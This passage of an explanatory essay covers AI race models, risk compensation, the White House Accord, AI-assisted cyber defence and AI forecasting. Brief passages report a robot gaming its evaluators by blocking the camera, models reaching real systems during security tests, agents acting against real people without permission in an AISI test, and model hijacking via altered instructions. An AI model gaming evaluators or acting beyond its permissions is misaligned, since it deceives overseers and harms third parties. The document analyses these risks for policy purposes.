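The size of the advance matters as well. If winning is worth 1, the state switches once the capable version's risk drops below 12%. An advance that leaves the risk above 12% changes nothing. One that brings it to between 12% and 2% makes the world more dangerous, and only one that brings it below 2% makes the world safer than before. Switching raises the state's own expected payoff from 0.36 to 0.40, while other countries face five times the risk and get nothing in return.

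Work on the careful version can instead reduce the risk. Suppose winning is worth 2 and researchers raise the careful version's chance of winning from 40% to 50%, leaving its risk at 2%. It is now worth 0.96, which beats the capable version's 0.90, so the state switches to it and the risk falls from 15% to 2%. Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by improving a less powerful version that states could use as a substitute, or by holding back a result until it is strong enough to cut the risk substantially. One of their concerns is fully autonomous weapons, because partial improvements could persuade governments to field weapons that are still dangerous.

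### How much of the benefit is lost

The example has only two versions, so a small improvement can cause a large jump in risk. If a state could choose from a continuous range of versions, it would probably move only slightly towards the riskier end. The usual comparison is with seat belts and bicycle helmets. People who wear them may take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the protection.

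Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager and his colleagues to build an interactive version of a related model, considers a net rise in risk highly unlikely in practice. In that model, risk rises only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The group worries more that competition will cancel the whole benefit, so that a breakthrough in alignment leaves AI systems about as risky as before.

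Safety improvements do make systems safer once companies reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed, because they can't turn further improvements into performance. Companies that care little about safety are probably at that limit already, so safety research may help most reliably among the least careful companies. Where companies are fairly cautious, only large improvements are sure to help.

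### The dangerous valley and the false sense of security

Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to release a finished system. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe and very safe systems. A developer will not release a system likely to cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would hurt the developer too. It will release a very safe one, which is mostly fine for everybody. Systems in the valley are safe enough to be worth the risk to the developer, who collects the profits, but not to society, which bears most of the harm. Alignment work that moves a system into the valley and no further makes things worse. The same can happen earlier, when a company decides whether to train a model.

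The dangerous valley doesn't require anyone to be wrong about the risk. The "false sense of security" problem does. Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which alignment work could lead people to underestimate the danger:

- **A system can look aligned when it isn't.** In one case from 2017, researchers trained a robot to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it.
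- **A method can work now and fail later.** Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in early 2023, and existing training methods could probably have made it less blatant. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft had not used them well. The episode did little harm and alerted many people to a problem that the same methods might not solve in stronger systems.
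- **Companies can engage in safetywashing.** This makes it harder for regulators and the public to tell how risky AI is.

The two problems need different remedies. Outside auditors can correct a false belief, and a company that keeps control of its model can change or withdraw it when a mistake comes to light. Neither measure gets a developer out of the valley if it knowingly accepts the risk. For that case, Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release, and strong security so that fewer people can release a dangerous model on their own.

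They also point out that aligning an AI with a malicious developer helps that developer do harm, which is a direct form of governance risk. They are still confident that alignment work will be very beneficial overall if its supporters take these precautions. They offer no measurements, so their paper is best read as a checklist to use before funding a project.

### Does it help to know a rival's strength?

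Better measurement of AI capabilities can correct false beliefs about rivals that make a race worse, but it can also make the race more dangerous. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who can see that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. For two bitter enemies with μ = 2, their formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if all capabilities are public.

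In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If a state's performance is *k* (its capability minus its spending on safety), its chance of beating state *j* is:

P(i wins) = e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

Here *e* is the constant 2.718 (rounded), and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is 0, the chance of winning is 50% regardless of the lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then brings a larger advantage.

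In this model, publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, but to drop their precautions to win if it reveals that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, public information becomes the more dangerous option when *m* passes about 6.

Cold War history illustrates both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without showing what it had. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a real and public demonstration by a close rival, and it made the United States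 hurry. The Americans failed to launch a satellite in December and succeeded with another in January.

These cases fit the model only loosely. A failed satellite launch did not threaten both countries with disaster, and national prestige would explain much of the hurry. It is also unclear how decisive an AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race is decisive when they expect fast, predictable progress. If so, publishing capabilities could become more dangerous as the path to powerful AI becomes clearer.

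In the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high shared risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition. Technology for checking that a competitor has paused could therefore help, even where a public ranking of capabilities would do harm.

### What people did in a simulated race

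Almost all of this is theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) is one of the few experiments. Paired participants each chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more right away, but it raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

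The results supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers registered before collecting the data. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. Their main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also made more unsafe choices than players who were ahead. The evidence for this second effect was weaker because it was just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another, and the effect depended on the player's own previous move. The researchers had not predicted these patterns, so a new experiment would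 have to confirm them.

The failed prediction is relevant to risk compensation. If people take more risks when a technology becomes safer, the 60% group should have played less safely than the 90% group, but it didn't. This is only one comparison in a game with small stakes, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the race models centre on a shared disaster. Still, the result gives some reason to think that competitors watch each other more closely than they watch the level of danger. Safety research would then affect their behaviour less, for better or worse, than the models suggest.

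### Safety spending against a common pace

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses a numerical model to compare more safety work with a slower race. In the model, three AI companies divide their computing power between research on more capable AI, safety research and serving customers. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A company that gets there early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

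Going slower leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability. A company that considers waiting another month weighs the danger this would avoid against what it would lose. If all three companies chose a pace together, they would accept the delay whenever it reduced the total hazard by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. Gan sets this at 0.25%. A company racing alone demands a much larger reduction:

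(N × r) + κ × (N − 1) × π = (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5) = 8.25%

*N* is the number of companies. It multiplies *r* because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The rest of the formula represents the incentive to race for the prize, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. A racing company therefore refuses many delays that would be worthwhile for the group.

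In Gan's main scenario the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe with probability 75%. The companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety. Gan then changes the rules:

| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race, 5% of computing power on safety | 75% |
| Race, 10% on safety | 67.5% |
| Race, 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| One company slows to the common pace, two keep racing | 57% |
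| Common pace with at most 12 months' delay, 5% on safety | 47% |
| Common pace with no limit on delay, 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| Common pace with no limit on delay, 25% on safety | 4.1% |

Risk compensation offsets only part of the benefit of safety work here. When every company has to spend 25% on safety, they raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to 75%. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Safety work still lowered the risk every time, so these results support it more than the contrast between 53.6% and 4.1% suggests.

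### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

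Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more or better safety work. The scenario with 25% spent on safety gives a rough idea of how much that might achieve. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding, but companies would still choose their own speed.

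This reading follows almost directly from the model, in which only the prize and the shared danger determine how fast companies move. If a real auditor found a serious fault and the company delayed a release to fix it, the accord would have slowed development in a way the model leaves out. Gan accepts that the model cannot show how well the audits will work.

### What drives Gan's numbers

The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. In a milder version, the risk of catastrophe is 25% with racing and 3.8% at the common pace. The common pace is still safer, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

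Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, then chose the strength of the prize to produce that result. The model can therefore show what might make companies race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do. If the race takes less than about 13 months, no prize strength produces the assumed behaviour.

Delay helps only if safety research makes steady progress while capability research waits. In the model, half of normal safety progress comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. Without that progress, delay would only prolong the danger, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

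The companies' payoffs exclude income from customers. In the scenario with 25% on safety, the companies put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. A real company would need the income and would probably speed up less, so the risk might fall further than 53.6%.

Reaching the very low figures also requires extraordinary restraint. With 5% spent on safety, the ideal common pace puts only 0.06% of computing power into capability research and takes 69 months instead of 18. If governments would accept only a year's delay, the risk is 47%, not far below the risk with 25% spent on safety and no limit on speed.

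### When safety research pays

One reply to the models is that their warning applies only to half-finished safety work, and that enough progress gets a technology out of the dangerous range. In the invented example, the research helps once the capable version's risk is below 2%. Stafford and colleagues also find that further improvements always help once a technology is safe enough. But researchers rarely know how close a technology is to that point, and it may stay in the dangerous range for years.

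As in the invented example, the effect on a race also depends on the kind of safety progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that decide how fast to advance while a safety threshold gradually rises. They are in danger only when their AI is more capable than the threshold. When safety progress raises the threshold faster, the companies are more likely to keep to a safe pace, presumably because they can then advance quickly without crossing it. Making it less dangerous to cross the threshold can have the opposite effect, because the companies race when that danger is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high.

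Another reply is to combine research with a rule. If a regulator banned any version with a disaster risk above 2%, the state in the example would have to keep using the careful version until the capable one was equally safe. The research could then never raise the risk. The rule would have to bind every competitor, and someone would have to be able to verify compliance. Subsidies alone are a poor substitute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety when those developers are only a little more careful than their competitors.

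Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a reason to expect safety methods that cause little delay to matter even when no rule requires them. Some developers may share the researchers' worries but feel unable to slow down, perhaps because they fear a less careful competitor. They will adopt whatever adds the most safety for the least delay, so methods that cause less delay help them directly. Developers under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will instead choose whatever satisfies those groups, which may not reduce risk the most.

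The essay also gives reasons to doubt that a legal cap on risk would work. It predicts that companies will run something like a 10% or 20% chance of an AI takeover each year. A government that believed those figures would take much more drastic action than a cap, and one that didn't would probably accept a risk assessment that was far too low.

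## Using AI to defend computer networks

A secure network benefits its owner even if no rival becomes more careful, so cyber defence avoids some of the problems that racing creates for other safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues expected it to lower governance risk by protecting powerful AI models from theft and hijacking, and by reducing the danger that attacks on power grids or military command systems set off a conflict between great powers.

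### Stolen and hijacked models

An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers it learned during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model anywhere and retrain it to ignore its developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that if software flaws let powerful models spread this way, the result might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons.

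An intruder who controls the computers around a model can hijack it without stealing a copy, by changing its instructions or feeding it false data. Alignment gives little protection against this, because a model that reliably obeys its operator will also obey someone who has stolen the operator's password.

The harm from the theft of a model depends partly on how soon the thief could have obtained a similar one legally. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In 2026, two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jump in ability as quickly.

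On those figures, guarding the weights of a released model keeps its hacking capabilities from the general public for a few months. The delay is longer if the developer has not released the model yet. A few months can be valuable if software makers use them to fix their products.

### Finding flaws and writing patches

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using AI for defensive tasks such as detecting intruders, finding flaws in code, and writing patches to repair those flaws. Finding flaws has advanced further than the other two.

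DARPA, the US military's research agency, used its AI Cyber Challenge to test how well AI systems could find and patch software flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software. Between them, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

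Planted flaws are easy to test with because the organisers know what each one does and can check whether a patch removes it. In ordinary software, nobody knows how many flaws remain, and a patch may break something that no test covers. The 18 real flaws are therefore better evidence of practical value, though they were few.

General-purpose models have since made searching for flaws much cheaper. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, describes a test in which seven publicly available models tried to find the same critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. An early attempt failed after 25 hours and $350. In July 2026 a model found the flaw for $43, and in September one found it for about $4. The test covered only one flaw, and Xint sells flaw-finding software, so the typical cost may have fallen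 less.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared how well two successive OpenAI models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

Defenders have used these abilities on a large scale. In remarks prepared for 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The number of flaws patched does not measure how many remain or how many users have installed the patches.

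### The race between patch and exploit

The *offence-defence balance* is how much money, skilled labour or time it takes to attack a network compared with defending it. When a flaw has just become public, time often matters most.

Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and publishes a patch on the same day. Attackers begin work on an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Meanwhile the owner of a website has to test and install the patch. The site is exposed for:

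Days exposed = days to patch − days until an exploit appears

If the answer is negative, the site is never exposed. These invented cases show what happens when one side gets faster:

| Days to patch | Days until an exploit appears | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | No end |

A site that patches on its usual 20-day schedule is safe in the first case but exposed for 19 days in the second. In the third case, AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times faster than in the first, and the site is still safe. Faster attacks are therefore most dangerous when defenders can't speed up at the same rate.

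Defenders are slow for several reasons. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, points to approvals, annual budgets and old machines, such as an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software depends on it. Attackers don't need a committee's approval. Rushing is also risky. Testing is meant to prevent failures like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

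Even so, the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The fourth case in the table supports faster patching, because patching in half a day closes the gap even if an exploit takes only a day. Few organisations could patch this quickly without automating much of the testing.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

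The example assumes that the patch is ready when the flaw becomes public and that every owner eventually installs it. Neither assumption fully held for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates more than 70% of websites use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, an attacker without a password could run code on servers that used PHP.

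People had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in several years. Work on a fix then stalled and restarted for months, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older software or requiring changes to many add-ons. The security team worked by consensus, few developers knew that part of the code well, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server.

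In 2026 researchers used AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP. A researcher at the security firm Calif reported critical remote code execution flaws on 11 August, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. Wiz's researchers said advanced models had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working exploit (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). This evidence of the danger ended hesitation over the flaws, and the PHP Foundation made fixing them its top security priority.

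The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after the report. The plan had been to keep the flaws secret until everyone could update at once, but rumours began two days before the release. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work, and copies spread after the company deleted it. The PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Another firm, Chainguard, then published software containing the fix a little early. The PHP Foundation said this let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

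Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) on versions too old to receive the patch. Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get the patch. Those systems match the last row of the table.

It is unclear how much damage followed. On the day of the release, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare reported attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Greig. A 4 November headline in Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as one that "ravages servers". By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Low damage could mean either that people exaggerated the danger or that they prevented the harm by acting quickly.

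*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concluded advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This is a real success for AI-assisted defence, although human auditors had already found one of the flaws, and AI mostly helped to prove how serious that one was.

The remaining bottleneck was human review. A week before the release, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explained that a small group of volunteers and paid developers handled reports about PHP's core, and that a member read each report and tried to reproduce the problem before deciding on it. AI can produce reports much faster than such a group can check them. The PHP Foundation called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026).

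In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the October release had only partly fixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Detecting intruders

Detection matters most when patching has failed. A defender who notices an intruder within an hour can disconnect the affected computers before the intruder reaches a model's weights or a power station's controls.

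Most activity on a network is harmless, which makes intrusions difficult to detect. Suppose a company's network records a million events a day, ten of them belong to an intruder, and a detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless events. It will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a hundred will be real. Staff may soon stop paying attention to them. Hendrycks and colleagues called this "alarm fatigue" and asked for detectors that miss few intrusions and rarely raise false alarms.

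Language models can now help by investigating the alarms. *The Tokenomics Problem Every SOC Team Is Facing* (Boles, 2026) identifies cost as the difficulty and suggests using AI in layers. If an investigation costs ten cents, checking the 1,009 alarms costs about $100 a day, while checking all one million events would cost $100,000. A company would therefore run a cheap detector on every event and an expensive model only on the alarms. But the expensive model would never examine the one malicious event in ten that the cheap detector missed.

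Attackers can also change their behaviour to avoid detection, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out in 2021. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 short challenges covering evasion, network attacks and flaw finding, the model solved 20 at least once.

### The Zero Energy test

A test that AISI ran on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and published in December shows how much AI models have improved at attacking networks. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and asks models to break into them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI.

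The new range, Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak route for models to find. This one had stronger controls and no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

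| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins took less than half the time and cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

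Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains why the results do not mean that any customer could use the model to break into a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with attacks, and a setup error gave the model a head start. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real defender might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about whether strong controls alone can keep a capable model out, but almost none about how well detection works.

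Models are also improving so fast that any single result soon goes out of date. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold, and later models have exceeded even that trend.

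Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. A company that stores such a model has to protect it from theft by attackers who may soon have a similar model. OpenAI says it has increased its testing of safeguards and security controls in response.

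### Can research be clearly defensive?

In the later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author repeated the 2021 advice to keep to clearly defensive techniques. For example, they considered detectors suitable but advised against automated penetration testers, which attack a network to find its weaknesses. They also said funders would need to strongly discourage work that creates new ways to attack.

The advice is hard to apply because most defensive tools have some use for an attacker:

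| Tool | Defender's use | Attacker's use |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detector | Notice a break-in | Practise until an attack goes unnoticed |
| Patch writer | Repair a flaw | Study the patch to learn what is wrong with unpatched systems |
| Flaw finder | Repair what it finds | Exploit what it finds |
| Automated penetration tester | Check whether defences hold | Break into someone else's network |

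Detectors are the most clearly defensive tools. Hendrycks and colleagues also listed flaw finders as defensive research, but these are less clearly defensive, since the same general skill that helped auditors find the PHP flaws also helped researchers build an exploit. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that attack and defence might have less in common in future, but the two have remained very close in the search for flaws.

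Recent attacks support the warning about penetration testers. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using software first designed for testing defences, often combined with cheap open models. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

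Testing a model's attack skills can cause harm. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. During a routine AISI test, AI agents also took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

A rule against funding AI tools that find software flaws would have achieved little by 2026. General-purpose models learn to find flaws as they get better at writing and understanding code, so attackers would have gained the ability anyway, and defenders would have fixed fewer flaws. The case for restraint is stronger for ready-made attack tools, because they save criminals the work of building their own.

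It may be more useful to ask who first gets AI that can find software flaws. A software maker can search its code before releasing it, and one good patch can protect millions of users. If vetted defenders have a strong model four to seven months before an equally capable open model appears, they have time for a repair like PHP's, which took 71 days once the work became urgent. Systems that never install the patch remain vulnerable despite the head start.

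Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began his argument with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. If this is right, the most useful technical work may be on reducing what slows defenders down, such as by automating patch testing, replacing unsupported software and making detection cheaper. This work would also help attackers less than another tool for finding flaws would.

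### Does better defence reduce conflict between states?

For AI tools to make great-power conflict less likely, they must first reduce successful cyberattacks. Governments must then see less to gain from cyberwarfare, or less reason to fear it, and become less likely to fight as a result.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. DARPA's competition and the Linux figures count repairs, not prevented break-ins. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, however, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks. There might have been more without the patches, but nobody can observe how many.

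Attacks on infrastructure are becoming more plausible. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview broke into AISI's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had broken in. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Even a large fall in break-ins would not show that war had become less likely. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict, and the blackout did not draw in another great power. The Stuxnet worm, which became public in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site without starting a war. These cases suggest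 that governments can suffer a serious cyberattack without escalating. But both attacks were limited, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a state lost its whole grid or could no longer trust its missile warnings.

The theoretical case for the later steps is better. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states tolerate each other's military preparations more easily when defence is cheaper than attack and when rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Cyber defence could help with the first condition but helps less with the second, because a government that sees its rival buying flaw-finding tools cannot know whether the rival plans to repair its own networks or break into someone else's.

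Better defence could also have unwanted effects. States learn about each other's intentions partly by breaking into each other's networks, so a government that can no longer do so may fear that its rivals' intentions are hostile. Some accounts describe Stuxnet, the cyberattack on an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, as an alternative to bombing Iran, which implies that a better-defended plant might have faced an air strike instead. And a state that trusts its defences may take more risks in a crisis.

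Crisis exercises could test some of this. Researchers could present groups of officials with the same confrontation and attempted attack on a power grid, but have the defences hold for some groups and fail for others. They could then compare how many chose to escalate. They could also vary how secure the officials believed their networks were before the attack, to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the damage.

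## Using AI to forecast world events for leaders

The forecasting tools that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 are partly meant to correct governments' misperceptions of their rivals before they lead to rash decisions. Hendrycks and a co-author later gave the example of an AI developer that might release its system too soon because it wrongly thinks its rivals are further ahead. The United States similarly overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s.

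Leaders already rely on forecasts, many of them poor. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts from the 1980s and found that they did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who did much better and called them "superforecasters". Researchers usually compare AI with this group, but a weaker system could still help a leader if it beat the advice they would otherwise get.

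A system's probabilities should be well calibrated, meaning they match how often events happen, but calibration alone is not enough. If one in ten border disputes leads to fighting, a system that assigns a 10% probability to every dispute is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a leader identify which disputes are dangerous.

### How an AI forecaster works

The best AI forecasters are usually language models inside a larger program that directs their research and combines their answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a leading system, built by the company Cassi AI. Asked whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by June, a system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

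1. It breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether talks are under way, and writes search queries for each.
2. It retrieves news and other data, then discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models read the material and estimate the probability.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces a final forecast.

Developers can also correct the system's final probability using its past record. If events it forecast at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, developers can lower its future 90% forecasts.

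AI's main advantage over human forecasters is speed. De Neufville (2026) estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster a week. A system from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one forecasting question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, about the Pope's travels.

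### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Over many questions, forecasters do best by giving the probability they really believe. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, the average scores are:

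| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 60% | (0.8 × 0.16) + (0.2 × 0.36) = 0.20 |
| 80% | (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16 |
| 100% | (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.20 |

A single score says little, because a good forecaster will sometimes give 80% to an event that doesn't happen.

### Early benchmarks

Hendrycks helped build Autocast, one of the first large tests of AI forecasting. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test, which has 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date. For each question, a model could read only articles published before the answer was known.

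The best model answered 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human participants' combined forecast and 50% for random guessing. The models were also badly calibrated. One had a calibration error of 40%, compared with 8% for the combined human forecast. Training a similar system to imitate the daily combined human forecasts reduced the error to 17%.

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues write that automated forecasting could help humanity deal with the "global turbulence and uncertainty created by AI systems" as they reshape society. They hoped that legislatures, regulators and company managers would eventually use such tools to make better decisions, which would make conflict less likely and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into a weapon.

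*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test of 1,000 questions whose answers were not yet known. The test replaces its questions regularly. On a sample of 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

### Has AI caught up with the best human forecasters?

Progress since then has been fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best language models had improved their Brier score from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. It projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around November 2026. The institute, which runs the benchmark and whose president is Tetlock, announced in July 2026 that several systems had probably done so. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

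In October, Harford gave the scores on an index where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
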